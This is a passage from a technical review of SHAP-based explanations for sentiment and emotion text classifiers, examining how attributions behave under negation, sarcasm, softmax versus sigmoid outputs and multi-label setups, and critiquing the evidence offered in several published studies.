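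Some commercial services return only the chosen label, without its probability. The payoff for each altered text is then 1 or 0, and a word that shifts the model's confidence without changing the label appears to have no effect in that text. Enouen and colleagues face a similar problem with generated answers. They treat each token as a voter and measure how often its presence makes the model choose a given answer. The same calculation would work for labels.

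## Sentiment classification: evaluative words and their context

The IMDb collection contains 50,000 film reviews, split evenly between positive and negative. Shanto and colleagues trained seven classifiers on half of the reviews and tested them on the rest. The classifiers included a linear support vector machine and RoBERTa, and they applied SHAP to both. The linear model is the better place to start because its SHAP values can be calculated by hand.

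### Checking SHAP against a linear model

The linear model represents a review by the TF-IDF values of its words. A word's value rises with how often it occurs in the review and falls with how many reviews contain it. Training gives each word a coefficient, and the score is the sum of every word's value times its coefficient, plus a constant. Shanto and colleagues use each word's product as its SHAP value. For example, if "excellent" has a coefficient of 3 and a value of 0.2 in a review, it adds 0.6 to the score whichever other words are present, so its Shapley value is 0.6 and does not need to be estimated.

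The product treats an absent word as having a value of 0. SHAP can also compare a review with the average review, which changes the attributions slightly. If "excellent" has an average value of 0.01, its attribution drops to 0.57. If "boring" has a coefficient of −4 and the same average value, it gets +0.04 in a review that never mentions it, because the absence of a negative word slightly raises the score.

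For the linear model, Shanto and colleagues list "good", "better" and "excellent" as positive words and "boring", "bad" and "detrimental" as negative ones. "Detrimental" is slightly surprising, but it can't be an artefact of SHAP, because the attribution only reflects the model's coefficient for that word. The model's features also include two- and three-word phrases, so "not good" can have its own coefficient. Adding such phrases raised accuracy by about 4 percent for the simpler models.

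RoBERTa has no coefficients to read, so Shanto and colleagues estimated its attributions by masking. They report only the words "excellent", "captivating" and "boring", and don't state how many reviews they explained. Their SHAP chart covers two other classifiers, a set of decision trees and an older type of neural network. For the transformers they print attention maps, which show the weights used to mix tokens and are not SHAP values, so those three words are the only SHAP evidence about the transformers. The transformers process at most 128 tokens of a review, and anything beyond that limit has no attribution.

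### Negation, contrast and aspect

The film-review example in SHAP's documentation prints every attribution for two reviews, each cut to 500 characters. One review calls a film entertaining and competent "but there is nothing that really blows you away", and later describes a plot device as "clever but hardly profound". In log-odds, "hardly profound" gets −1.06, the largest negative attribution after "but" and "nothing". On the probability scale, the software scored the two words separately, giving "hardly" −0.035 and "profound" −0.018. "Profound" is a word of praise, but part of its attribution comes from versions of the text that include "hardly".

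"But" gets −1.74 before "there is nothing", compared with +0.10 before "hardly profound" and +0.76 in the other review. "But" may give more weight to the clause that follows it. In the other review, that clause is an insult containing "good", and if the classifier treats it as praise, "but" should raise the positive score. The small positive value before "hardly profound" doesn't fit this explanation, so it remains a guess. "But" has no consistent sentiment that a global ranking could show. Its three attributions average −0.29, and their absolute values average 0.87.

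The other review is scathing about a science-fiction series and complains of cheap sets and stilted dialogue, yet DistilBERT gives it a 92 percent probability of being positive. In the SHAP plot, a single "good" has an attribution of 0.268, more than half of the total rise of 0.487 above the base value. The word comes at the end of the shortened text, where the writer concedes that some people think *Babylon 5* is good science fiction. The classifier has apparently counted praise that the writer attributes to others, and the cut removed whatever the writer said next. SHAP is most useful when it turns a puzzling error into a specific hypothesis like this one, which could be tested by deleting the clause and scoring the review again.

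Classifiers have more trouble with double negation. Shanto and colleagues report an error rate of 16.8 percent on reviews with complex negation, compared with 7.9 percent on standard reviews, and their classifiers often labelled "not without its advantage" as negative. In *EXSUM*, Zhou, Ribeiro and Shah (2022) studied a RoBERTa model trained on short film-review excerpts and found that words such as "not", "no" and "nothing" almost always had negative attributions, whatever the sentiment of the word they modified. If Shanto and colleagues' classifiers behave similarly, this may help to explain their errors, because two negators would lower the sentiment score when they should cancel out.

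The sign of a word's SHAP value also depends on what the classifier predicts. *XAI-enhanced Comparative Opinion Mining via Aspect-based Scoring and Semantic Reasoning* (Le, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) presents a model that compares two beer reviews by the same person on taste, aroma, appearance and palate. In one pair, the model rated the first beer higher on taste. "Wonderful" and "balanced" supported that prediction, and "beautiful" opposed it. The model rated the same beer lower on appearance, and "beautiful" strongly supported that prediction. Le and colleagues conclude that the model has learned to associate "beautiful" with appearance and to treat it as misleading for taste.

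A simpler explanation is that "beautiful" may come from the review of the second beer, where praise would count against "the first is better" and in favour of "the first is worse". The attributions are consistent with both explanations. Adjectives are also prominent partly because one of the model's two branches rates each sentence by averaging dictionary scores for its adjectives.

### Sarcasm, slang and emoji

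Shanto and colleagues report their highest error rate, 18.9 percent, for sarcasm. One sentence that was always misclassified is "Just what I needed, another terribly written superhero movie", which they attribute to the classifiers reading it literally. That explanation is incomplete, since a literal reading of "terribly written" is negative and would give the right label. Perhaps "just what I needed" outweighed it. The paper doesn't include a SHAP plot of the sentence, which could have shown whether it did.

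Even a faithful plot might not explain much. Sarcasm often lies in the clash between a phrase of praise and the situation it describes, and a list of word scores doesn't show that clash. *A Transformer and Prototype-based Interpretable Model for Contextual Sarcasm Detection* (2025) makes a related objection that word-level methods, including SHAP, can give similar weights to many different words when sarcasm relies on analogy rather than openly emotional words. The resulting plot is nearly flat, so a reader can't tell from it why the classifier chose its label.

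Tweets add slang and emoji. Kokalj and colleagues trained their BERT classifier on 87,428 hand-labelled English tweets. In the one tweet they explain, "hate" contributes strongly to the negative prediction and "lol" slightly opposes it. Their method treats each emoji as a separate player, but they removed all punctuation except exclamation and question marks, so scare quotes, a common sign of irony, could not receive an attribution.

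Velampalli, Muniyappa and Saxena (2025), in *Performance Evaluation of Sentiment Analysis on Text and Emoji Data*, tested emoji on their own. Their classifiers, which use sentence-level vectors, labelled every emoji from the training data correctly but failed on new ones, and accuracy on emoji-only data was about 70 percent. SHAP can't reveal this weakness when a text is a single emoji, because the only feature's attribution must equal the score minus the base value, so the plot just restates the prediction.

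On text, the same classifiers reached about 98 percent, but the labels make that figure hard to interpret. Velampalli and colleagues collected 2,252 tweets about a US work permit by searching for two opposing hashtags, and used the hashtag as the label. A classifier that always answered "positive" would have been right 89 percent of the time. They also don't describe removing the hashtags, and if these stayed in the tweets, a classifier could have predicted the label from them alone.

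Jahin, Shovon and colleagues (2024) also used automatic labels in *A Hybrid Transformer and Attention Based Recurrent Neural Network*. Their classifier combines RoBERTa with further layers and reached 94 percent accuracy on British tweets about COVID-19. They say they compared three lexicon-based labelling methods, but in a figure caption they name a pre-trained RoBERTa model as the labeller. If a word list helped determine the labels, that alone would make emotional words dominate a faithful SHAP plot. They explain how to read their SHAP charts but don't mention any influential words in their discussion.

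### Odd attributions and layer-by-layer SHAP

When an attribution looks wrong to a reader, the main possible causes are that the classifier learned something unexpected, the tokenizer split a word, or the estimate is poor. Yeung, Frasincar and van der Knaap, in *Explaining a Deep Learning Model for Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis Using SHAP*, computed exact Shapley values for whole words, which leaves the classifier and the masking method as possible causes. Their system judges the sentiment towards one target in a restaurant review. Hand-written rules decided 402 of 650 test cases, and a neural network using BERT's word vectors decided the other 248. The Shapley values explain the network's predictions.

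One sentence praises a bus boy who "even spotted that my table was shaking" and steadied it for the writer. The network nevertheless gave negative sentiment a 58 percent probability. Yeung and colleagues explained this prediction in two ways, masking words either before or after BERT turned them into vectors:

| Word | Attribution to "negative", masking before BERT | Attribution to "negative", masking after BERT |
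|---|---|---|
| shaking | 0.064 | 0.009 |
| the | 0.035 | 0.057 |
| spotted | 0.013 | 0.037 |
| my | 0.024 | −0.021 |
| for | −0.055 | −0.029 |

SHAP ranked "shaking" first when words were masked before BERT. When BERT's output vectors were masked instead, "the" ranked first and "shaking" almost disappeared. By that stage, BERT has mixed information from the whole sentence into every vector. Removing the vector for "shaking" therefore leaves some information about the word in the other vectors, and the vector for "the" can carry information about much more than that word.

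The base value matters more here than any word. With everything masked except "bus boy", the network already favoured the wrong label, giving negative sentiment 46 percent and positive 40 percent. The 13 other words together added only 12 percentage points, about half of them from "shaking". A reader who looks only at the top word would miss this and conclude that the shaking table caused the mistake.

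This comparison is a reason to interpret layer-by-layer SHAP with caution. The method applies the Shapley calculation inside a transformer to show how each part of the network contributes. Its players are the vectors at a given layer, such as an embedding, encoder or attention layer. The values can be exact for the game defined at each layer, but a vector in a later layer no longer represents only the word printed beside it. A change in the score for "the" from one layer to the next therefore doesn't show that the word itself became more important. The change may only reflect information from other words that has moved into its position.

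The network correctly gave a negative label to a second sentence, in which a diner says that "the prices should have been lower" given how much food was served. "Lower" had the largest attribution in favour of that label, 0.060. "Should" had the largest attribution in magnitude, −0.069, and counted against the label, even though "should have been lower" is the complaint. Perhaps the network learned "should" from recommendations such as "you should try the fish". The attributions are exact, so more computing time would not change them.

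The likely cause varies from word to word. In a film review, a positive attribution for "neither" may be sensible in "neither dull nor predictable" but is suspicious in "neither funny nor moving", particularly since Zhou and colleagues found negators to be negative almost everywhere. A positive attribution for a surname such as "Parker" could mean that reviews in the training data praised films involving someone of that name. It could also belong to one piece of a split surname, or be a share of the credit for a phrase, which Partition SHAP divides equally when it runs out of evaluations.

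Simple checks can separate these possibilities. Printing the tokens shows whether the name was split, and a larger evaluation budget shows whether the value is stable. Replacing "Parker" with several other surnames is more informative. If the score drops each time, the classifier has probably learned something about that name. If the score hardly changes, the attribution may come from masking, which leaves the sentence without a surname.

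### From selected examples to explicit rules

Most of these studies support general statements about a classifier with very few explanations:

| Study and data | Model and result | SHAP method | Texts explained | Words reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shanto and colleagues, film reviews | RoBERTa, 93.0% accuracy | Masking | Not stated | "excellent", "captivating", "boring" |
| SHAP documentation, film reviews | DistilBERT, accuracy not stated | Partition SHAP | 2 in detail, 20 in summary charts | "good", "Worth", "but", "nothing" |
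| Le and colleagues, beer reviews | BERT-based, F1 score of 58.4% | Mask tokens | 1 pair shown, for two aspects | "wonderful", "balanced", "beautiful" |
| Yeung and colleagues, restaurant reviews | BERT vectors with a further network, accuracy not stated | Exact Shapley values | 2 in detail, 12 in a global ranking | "!", "plenty", "sure", "not" |
| Kokalj and colleagues, tweets | BERT, 66.6% accuracy | Kernel SHAP on whole words | 1 | "hate", "lol" |
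| Jahin and colleagues, tweets | RoBERTa with further layers, 94% accuracy | Not specified | 1 in detail, plus summary charts | None named |
| Velampalli and colleagues, tweets and emoji | Sentence vectors with neural networks, about 98% accuracy on text | Not specified | 7 | None named |
| Zhou and colleagues, film-review excerpts | RoBERTa, 95.6% accuracy | Partition SHAP | 2,210 | Rules for nine groups of words |

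(The F1 score combines the share of a model's positive calls that are correct with the share of true cases it finds.)

Velampalli and colleagues examined seven texts, four of them made up only of emoji, and reported seeing no bias in the model. Seven texts are too few to rule out bias. The global ranking by Yeung and colleagues has a similar weakness, because some of its averages probably come from a single occurrence of a word. "Shaking", "lower" and "should" have average attributions of 0.06, 0.06 and 0.08, which match their values in the two sentences above. Odder entries such as "yuppies" and "pacific" may also come from one occurrence each.

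Zhou and colleagues developed ExSum, short for "explanation summary", to turn readers' impressions of explanations into testable claims. In one positive sentence, "memorable" has an attribution of 0.48 and "for" has −0.02, on a scale where the largest attribution in the test set is 1. A reader would naturally infer that strongly positive words have high attributions and that small grammatical words hardly matter. ExSum turns each inference into a rule that specifies which words it covers and the range their attributions should fall in. The first inference becomes the rule that any word more positive than "memorable", according to the dataset's sentiment scores, has an attribution between 0.48 and 1.

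The rule's coverage, the share of all words to which it applies, is 1.6 percent. Its validity, the share of those words whose attributions fall in the predicted range, is only 3.1 percent. For the rule to hold 90 percent of the time, the range has to stretch from −0.01 to 1, so it shows little more than that very positive words rarely have negative attributions. The second inference holds more often, but still only 64 percent of grammatical words have attributions between −0.05 and 0.05.

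The third measure, sharpness, penalizes vague rules. It is 1 minus the probability that a randomly chosen word's attribution falls in the rule's range. The original "memorable" rule has a sharpness of 99.8 percent but is almost never right, while the stretched version has a sharpness of 28.6 percent and is right 90.4 percent of the time.

Looking at more examples helps less than one might hope. Zhou and colleagues simulated several ways of generalising from 1, 10 or 30 explained sentences. For grammatical words, a range fitted to ten random sentences held 84 percent of the time on average. Averaging that range with the prior belief that these words don't matter to a sentiment model made the summary worse. The resulting range held only 56 percent of the time, and 57 percent with 30 sentences.

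Zhou and colleagues then wrote nine rules using 300 sentences and tested them on the other 1,910. Together the rules covered every word and held 89.4 percent of the time, but their sharpness was only 26.2 percent, which means that ranges this wide would hold for about 74 percent of words by chance. They call the result a crude understanding.

The rules corrected some of the researchers' first impressions. After noticing positive attributions for several people's names, they expected a rule that names are positive, but across the whole construction set names had small attributions, mostly between −0.06 and 0.1. Grammatical words leaned slightly positive. Zhou and colleagues trace this to masking, because removing such words makes a sentence ungrammatical and the classifier scores ungrammatical sentences as more negative. Strongly negative adjectives were the most predictable group, while weakly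 positive words quite often had negative attributions.

Each set of ExSum rules took about three hours to write, and the sentiment rules depend on a dataset with a sentiment score for each word. ExSum also summarises attributions without testing them. If SHAP's attributions misrepresent the classifier, an ExSum rule can summarise them accurately and still be wrong about the classifier.

### Why a plausible sentiment plot is weak evidence

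SHAP plots are easiest to read for sentiment classification because readers know in advance which words should matter. But it is hard to learn much about the classifier from them, since a method that ignored the classifier and looked up each word in a sentiment dictionary would also highlight "excellent" and "boring".

One sensible-looking plot is only weak evidence that an explanation method is faithful. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a faithful method produces a sensible-looking plot for 95 percent of film reviews and an unfaithful one does so for 85 percent. A reader who starts out undecided and sees one such plot should raise their confidence that the method is faithful from 50 to 53 percent. Further plots would add evidence only if they were sampled fairly, not picked because they made good illustrations.

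The IMDb comparison has the same problem. "Excellent" and "boring" appear in the word lists for both the linear model and RoBERTa, so they don't explain why RoBERTa labelled about 850 more of the 25,000 test reviews correctly. The difference presumably lies in how RoBERTa handles the surrounding words, where a reader's expectations are least reliable.

A surprising attribution can therefore be better evidence than an expected one that SHAP is picking up something about the classifier. Zhou and colleagues report an attribution of −0.82 for "same" in the sentence "They felt like the same movie to me". The complaint depends on that word, but a sentiment dictionary would have missed it because "same" has almost no sentiment of its own. Surprising attributions still need testing, since an unfaithful method can also produce them.

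## Emotion and multi-label classification: a separate explanation for each label

Most of the sentiment classifiers in the previous section chose between positive and negative. One attribution per word was enough, because a word that raised the probability of positive lowered the probability of negative by the same amount. Emotion classifiers can have six, 11 or 28 labels, each with its own score. SHAP explains each score separately, so a token has one attribution per label, and a tweet of 20 tokens with 11 possible emotions has 220 attributions.

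A classifier returns scores for all its labels each time it processes an altered text, so explaining extra labels adds little computing time. Extra labels make the explanation harder to read, and papers often show the attributions for a single label or merge all the labels into one ranking. The meaning of the attributions also depends on whether the scores come from softmax or sigmoid outputs.

### How labels compete for probability

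Softmax probabilities sum to 1 for every altered copy of a text, including the fully masked one, so their total stays the same when token *i* joins a set of tokens *S*. With *p*<sub>*k*</sub> as the probability of label *k*, the marginal contributions cancel out:

$$\sum_k \bigl(p_k(S \cup \{i\}) - p_k(S)\bigr) = 1 - 1 = 0$$

The weights in the Shapley formula are the same for every label, so a token's attributions across the labels also sum to 0. Owen values sum to 0 across the labels too, as do a word's signed attributions averaged over many texts.

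Take an invented classifier with three labels, joy, love and sadness, and the text "we won darling". With no words present, each label has a raw score of −1. "Won" adds 2 to the raw score for joy, "darling" adds 2 to the raw score for love, and "we" changes nothing. If the classifier uses softmax, the attributions are:

| Softmax | Joy | Love | Sadness | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base value | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 1 |
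| "we" | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| "won" | 0.408 | −0.273 | −0.135 | 0 |
| "darling" | −0.273 | 0.408 | −0.135 | 0 |
| Full text | 0.468 | 0.468 | 0.063 | 1 |

With the same raw scores and a separate sigmoid for each label, they are:

| Sigmoid | Joy | Love | Sadness | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base value | 0.269 | 0.269 | 0.269 | 0.807 |
| "we" | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| "won" | 0.462 | 0 | 0 | 0.462 |
| "darling" | 0 | 0.462 | 0 | 0.462 |
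| Full text | 0.731 | 0.731 | 0.269 | 1.731 |

In the softmax version, "won" adds 0.408 to the probability of joy, and the probability of love falls by two thirds of that amount. "Won" has no effect on the raw score for love, so its attribution for love is negative only because the labels' probabilities have a fixed total. Conversely, a word that only lowered the raw score for love would get positive attributions for joy and sadness, even if the classifier had learned no connection between the word and either emotion.

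In the sigmoid version, "won" gets an attribution of 0 for love, and both joy and love end up above the usual threshold of 0.5. A word can support every label at once or oppose them all. The network can still learn that signs of joy make anger less likely, since the labels share most of their parameters, but the sigmoid function does not require this. A negative attribution is therefore more informative with sigmoid outputs than with softmax.

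A word's attributions sum to zero across labels on the probability scale, but they need not on other scales. In log-odds, the softmax attributions of "won" are 2 for joy, −1.43 for love and −1 for sadness, which sum to −0.43. Explaining the raw scores would show that "won" affects only joy, but raw scores are ambiguous too, because adding the same number to all of them changes no probability. For a question such as "why joy and not love?", the difference between the two raw scores is a better payoff, because anything common to both labels cancels out. With this payoff, the attributions are 2 for "won" and −2 for "darling".

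### A class with only negative words

The zero sum helps explain an odd result in *Explainable Collaborative Problem Solving Diagnosis with BERT using SHAP*. Wong, Bulathwela and Cukurova (2025) fine-tuned BERT to classify what students said while solving a problem together, and one of their models labelled each utterance as neutral, negative or positive in feeling. They ran Partition SHAP on the test utterances, averaged each word's signed attributions for each label, and listed the 20 words with the largest averages in magnitude. All 20 words for the neutral label had negative values, so the list contains no words that, on average, pushed the model towards neutral.

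Eighteen of those 20 words also appear in the list for the negative label, with positive values of almost the same size. "Huh", for example, has −0.77 for neutral and 0.78 for negative. Five words appear in all three lists:

| Word | Neutral | Negative | Positive | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | −0.46 | 0.50 | −0.05 | −0.01 |
| oh | −0.32 | 0.35 | −0.03 | 0 |
| hate | −0.23 | 0.30 | −0.07 | 0 |
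| zero | −0.20 | 0.25 | −0.04 | 0.01 |
| confusing | −0.19 | 0.23 | −0.04 | 0 |

The sums are 0 to within rounding error, which indicates that the attributions are in softmax probabilities, although Wong and colleagues don't state the scale. The lists for neutral and negative are therefore largely the same list with the signs reversed, so they are not two independent findings about what the classifier has learned.

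Wong and colleagues suggest that the classifier treats neutral as the opposite of the other two states. The average fall of 0.77 supports this. A probability can't fall by more than its starting level, so the classifier gave neutral an average probability of at least 77 percent when "huh" was missing. Neutral is apparently its default label when it finds no emotional word, even though its training data contained more negative utterances (736) than neutral ones (455).

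The attributions for the positive label are all tiny, at most 0.07 in magnitude. Wong and colleagues take this to mean that small contributions were enough to influence the classification, but a simpler explanation is that the label is rare. Only 31 of the 1,222 training utterances were positive, so the classifier presumably gives most utterances a near-zero probability of being positive, whatever words they contain. Its F1 score was 0.400 for positive utterances, compared with 0.878 for neutral and 0.914 for negative.

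A reader who looks at only one label can misjudge the effect of "congratulations". Its attribution is 0.07 for positive, which looks sensible, and −0.19 for neutral. It isn't in the top 20 for negative, but if its attributions sum to 0 like those of the other words, its value for negative would be about 0.12, so it would push predictions towards negative more than towards positive. Perhaps the classifier has learned that outbursts of any kind are usually negative, since negative training examples outnumber positive ones by nearly 24 to 1.

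A second model, which assigned the same kind of talk to one of ten problem-solving classes, also has a class whose top words mostly have negative SHAP values. This class, "regulating scripting", covers talk about organising the team around the task instructions, while "using scripting" covers talk about carrying them out. Eighteen of the top 20 words for "regulating scripting" are negative, and 12 of those 18 support either "using scripting" or "building shared understanding". "Derive", for instance, has a value of −0.57 for "regulating scripting" and 0.82 for "using scripting". The two words with positive values, "02" and "ten", have no obvious connection with organising a team.

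The classifier still did fairly well on this class, with an F1 score of 0.624. Wong and colleagues conclude that good performance does not guarantee a reasonable explanation. If these attributions are also in probabilities, "regulating scripting" is another fallback, because the classifier gave it an average probability of at least 57 percent when "derive" was missing. A list of words may be unable to explain such a prediction, since it depends on the absence of the other classes' distinctive vocabulary.

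The positive words for the other two classes are easier to interpret. "Radius", "diagram", "angle" and "wheelbase" support "building shared understanding", and all four occur in the mathematics problem that the students were solving. "Researcher", "contribute" and "support" favour "using scripting" and occur in the instructions. Wong and colleagues see this as evidence that the classifier makes meaningful distinctions, but it may equally have learned the vocabulary of this one worksheet. Students working on a different problem, such as one about probability, would be unlikely to say words like "wheelbase".

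They do identify one word, "alcohol", as spurious. It supports three problem-solving classes, apparently because the problem concerned the width of a road and students began talking about drunk driving. The classifier never predicted two of those classes in the test. SHAP explains each label's score whether or not the classifier predicts that label, so a word can have a positive attribution for a label that the classifier never predicts.

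### One ranking for six emotions

In *Explainable Transformer Models for Human Emotion Recognition*, Azhar, Riaz and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned RoBERTa on short English texts, each labelled as anger, fear, joy, love, sadness or surprise. The model labelled 92.4 percent of the test texts correctly. They explained its predictions with SHAP, LIME, attention maps and integrated gradients. Integrated gradients adds up the score's sensitivity to each token along a path from a blank input to the actual one.

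The researchers sampled 100 test texts, keeping the proportions of the six emotions, and used SHAP to rank words by mean absolute attribution. The top words were "cold" (0.84), "outraged" (0.80), "fearful" (0.54), "hated" (0.53), "really" (0.51) and "irritated" (0.47). Since the classifier uses softmax, each of these words has six attributions that sum to 0 on the probability scale, but the ranking gives only one number per word. A reader can guess which emotion "outraged" supports, but "cold" could support sadness, anger or fear, and "really" could support any of the six.

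Some averages may come from a single occurrence of a word, as in the restaurant-review ranking by Yeung and colleagues. The 100 texts contain only about 1,900 words, so the value of 0.84 for "cold" may come from one or two sentences in which the prediction depended almost entirely on that word.

Azhar and colleagues explain only one text in detail, and they give its base value as 0.999. On a probability scale, this would mean that the classifier gave the label a probability of 99.9 percent before any word was visible, so the words could add at most 0.001. The number is more likely to be the final score, in which case the words could account for nearly all of it.

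Azhar and colleagues conclude from the rankings that the classifier relies on emotional meaning and not on surface correlations or artefacts of the dataset. They cite agreement between the methods as strong evidence, but they did not measure it, and they report that LIME's rankings often differ substantially from SHAP's. The journal version, *Explainable transformer models for human emotion recognition* (2026), repeats the claim of strong agreement and draws direct implications for mental health support systems. A list of words is weak support for those implications, since a person in distress may not describe their feelings in such explicit terms.

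Najm and colleagues fine-tuned DistilBERT, BERT and RoBERTa on the GoEmotions collection of Reddit comments, reduced to six emotions, and used SHAP to compare them. The models had similar macro-F1 scores (the average of the F1 scores for each label): 0.816 for DistilBERT, 0.806 for BERT and 0.825 for RoBERTa. All three agreed on joy every time, but their predictions varied on sadness and fear, and SHAP identified partly different influential tokens for each model.

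This design can reveal that classifiers with nearly equal scores depend on different words, which a single model's plot can't show. Najm and colleagues suggest that such differences can shed light on the semantic and cultural complexity of emotional language. The differences could also arise because RoBERTa splits words differently from BERT, or because two copies of the same model can learn somewhat different patterns if training starts from different random numbers. Training BERT several times and comparing the copies would show how much disagreement to expect when the architecture and language stay the same.

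### Several emotions in one text

Reducing GoEmotions to six emotions makes classification much easier. The full dataset has 28 labels, including neutral, and a comment can have several of them. *An innovative 3D attention mechanism for multi-label emotion classification* presents a classifier with a sigmoid output for each of the 28 labels. The classifier has a macro-F1 score of 0.56, and its F1 scores for individual emotions range from 0.90 for gratitude to 0.00 for grief.

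The paper uses a sentence of mixed emotions as an example, "He was just amazing, best contract ever, so sad when we lost him," with the labels admiration, sadness and grief. It compares the explanations for the three labels using LIME, not SHAP. "Sad" and "lost" count towards both sadness and grief. "Amazing" counts towards admiration and weakly towards grief, but against sadness.

With sigmoid outputs, a word that raises the admiration score need not lower the sadness score, so the fact that "amazing" does both presumably reflects something the classifier learned. The result for grief is less convincing. The paper suggests that the model recognises that positive words can appear in a sad context, which would be a subtle thing to learn, since people do praise those they have lost. But an F1 score of 0.00 means that the model found essentially none of the grief comments in the test data, so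 although the plot shows what moves the grief score, that score is no guide to whether a comment expresses grief.

The paper shows SHAP values only for admiration, in two panels. One explains a score of about 0.996 and the other a score of 0.00438, which the paper describes as overall positive and negative emotion. The scores sum to 1 within rounding error, so they are more likely to be the probabilities that admiration does and does not apply. If so, the panels should be mirror images, because a word that adds 0.3 to one probability must subtract 0.3 from the other. But the paper describes "amazing" as having the largest effect in the first panel and only a minor one in the second, so either the panels show something else or the description is wrong.

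Emotional words also enter this model in a second way. For every comment, the model receives a polarity label from another RoBERTa classifier and an intensity score from VADER, a tool that rates text using rules and a dictionary of emotional words. Removing both inputs reduced macro-F1 from 0.56 to 0.45. If the software recalculates the intensity score for each altered text, the attribution of "sad" could partly reflect its dictionary rating.

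*Interpreting BERT Using LIME and SHAP* (Shukla, 2025) proposes a general procedure for interpreting multi-label BERT classifiers, with a case study that predicts film genres from plot summaries. As with emotions, a word can affect each label differently. "Haunted" might support horror and oppose comedy, but do neither in a horror comedy. Shukla compares LIME and SHAP on fidelity, consistency, stability and the amount of computation required, and recommends combining LIME's intuitive explanations of single cases with SHAP's more consistent global view. The paper describes its visualisations as synthetic, so they illustrate how to read such figures but are not evidence of what a classifier learned.

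### Attributions against written explanations

A large language model can explain its labels in sentences, which may suit mixed emotions better than a separate bar chart for each emotion. Fahim Siddiqui, Inkpen and Gelbukh (2024), in *Towards Interpretable Emotion Classification*, compared the two on tweets from SemEval 2018, a shared task with 11 emotions. They fine-tuned RoBERTa and explained its predictions with SHAP and LIME. They also had GPT-4 label the tweets without any training examples and explain its choices in words. GPT-4's explanations scored 59.66 percent on what they call the BERT score, compared with 54.17 percent for SHAP's and 53.22 percent for LIME's.

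Siddiqui (2025), in *Explainable Emotion Classification in Social Media*, a doctoral thesis by the first author of that study, explains how the measure works:

1. Collect the explanations that a method produces for a model's predictions.
2. Train a separate BERT classifier to predict the emotion labels from the explanations alone, without the tweets.
3. Use this classifier's accuracy on new explanations as the score.

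If an explanation contains what mattered for the decision, another classifier should be able to recover the decision from it. The thesis calls this property sufficiency.

The measure favours written explanations for a reason unrelated to their quality. GPT-4 can write that a tweet "expresses anger", and the second classifier can then copy the label from the explanation, even if the reasons given are wrong. A list of SHAP words seldom contains the name of the emotion. A simple control would be to remove all emotion names from GPT-4's explanations before scoring them, though synonyms would still reveal much of the answer.

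The comparison also changes both the model and the type of explanation, because the SHAP values explain RoBERTa and the sentences explain GPT-4. Part of the gap could come from differences between the models' labels. Asking GPT-4 to explain RoBERTa's predictions would separate the two effects. However, GPT-4 could write a convincing account of a prediction without any information about how RoBERTa works, and the account might still score well, because the measure tests whether an explanation points to the label, not whether it describes how the model reached it. SHAP values are at least computed from the model's outputs on altered texts.

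Siddiqui acknowledges that the measure is imperfect but defends it as automatic and much cheaper than human judges. Siddiqui then trains language models that produce labels and explanations together, and reports a sufficiency score of 63.66 percent for them. Three evaluators also rated 300 explanations from each of six models for correctness, clarity, helpfulness and length. Siddiqui was one of the evaluators. The other two had annotated the data used to teach the models which explanations people prefer, so they had helped set the standards by which they judged the models.

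The studies differ widely in how far they check their explanations:

| Study | Labels and model | Explanation | Check on the explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wong and colleagues | 3 affective states and 10 problem-solving classes, BERT | Partition SHAP | Compared top words with the task materials |
| Azhar and colleagues | 6 emotions, RoBERTa | SHAP and three other methods | None; asserted agreement without measuring it |
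| Najm and colleagues | 6 emotions, three transformers | SHAP | Compared influential tokens across models |
| *An innovative 3D attention mechanism* | 28 emotion labels, XLNet with added attention layers | LIME and SHAP | None; displayed one sentence |
| Shukla | Film genres, BERT | LIME and SHAP | Compared fidelity and stability |
| Fahim Siddiqui and colleagues | 11 emotions, RoBERTa and GPT-4 | SHAP, LIME and written explanations | Tested whether a second classifier could recover the label |

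Among the emotion studies, only Fahim Siddiqui and colleagues quantified the quality of their explanations. In their comparison, Wong and colleagues tested plausibility, meaning whether the top words make sense for the class, and this was still enough to expose the word "alcohol".

### Emotion or only its vocabulary

When SHAP ranks emotional words such as "fearful" highest, the classifier may have recognised that the writer is afraid, or it may have learned only that "fearful" goes with the label fear. When writers name their feelings, both possibilities would lead to the same labels and similar SHAP plots, so more examples of that kind can't show which is true. For instance, one of the texts that Azhar and colleagues explain has a writer "feeling rather rotten", which a classifier could label as sadness with little understanding of people.

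For some sets of labels, the distinction hardly applies. Wong and colleagues' coding scheme counts vulgar expressions and verbal signs of bewilderment as indicators of a negative state, so a classifier that responds to "huh" and "shit" is following the scheme. This doesn't show that the students felt bad, since "huh" can also be a sign of interest.

Texts that imply an emotion without naming it are more revealing. "The surgeon came out and would not look at us" conveys dread, but none of its words belong in an emotion dictionary. In *When Text Is Not Enough*, Chirowski, Czerniak and colleagues (2026) come close to testing such texts with unscripted dialogue from a Polish television cooking contest. They transcribed the speech, machine-translated it into English and labelled each sentence with a fine-tuned RoBERTa classifier. Native Polish speakers labelled 791 test sentences by hand while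 consulting the recordings, so the correct labels can reflect a tone of voice or an expression that the words don't convey.

RoBERTa labelled 75.5 percent of these sentences correctly, while labelling every sentence "surprise" would have achieved 52.2 percent. It mislabelled 18 of the 35 angry sentences, most often as joy or surprise. Chirowski and colleagues suggest that it detected the intensity of the language but often failed to distinguish pleasant feelings from unpleasant ones.

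To examine the errors, they used Gradient × Input, which multiplies the numbers representing each token by the score's sensitivity to them. Unlike SHAP, it does not mask any words, so the two methods could highlight different ones. Single words often dominated the wrong predictions:

- "High stakes, you only win by taking risks" was angry according to the annotators. The classifier chose disgust, with "risks" as the most influential word.
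- "We all expected something completely different" was neutral. The classifier chose joy, and "expected" and "different" had the most influence.
- The Polish word "granat" means pomegranate in this programme, but the translation software sometimes turned it into "grenade", which produced false signals of anger or fear.

In the case of the grenade errors, a reader who noticed that everyone was cooking would suspect a mistake, but the classifier received one sentence at a time, so it often lacked that context.

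In one error that suggests the opposite, RoBERTa labelled "I love to eat good things" as neutral, despite "love" and "good", while the annotators labelled it as joy. A system that only looked up emotional words would probably have got this right, so RoBERTa evidently combines words in some way.

Reliance on vocabulary can't explain all of these errors. People who read "High stakes, you only win by taking risks" without hearing it might not detect anger either. Chirowski and colleagues attributed 9.7 percent of the errors to translation, and the training labels came from another company's automated system, whose labeling patterns the classifier may have learned. Asking a second group of people to label the sentences from the text alone would show how much emotion the text contains. Only errors on sentences that those readers label correctly would count against the classifier.

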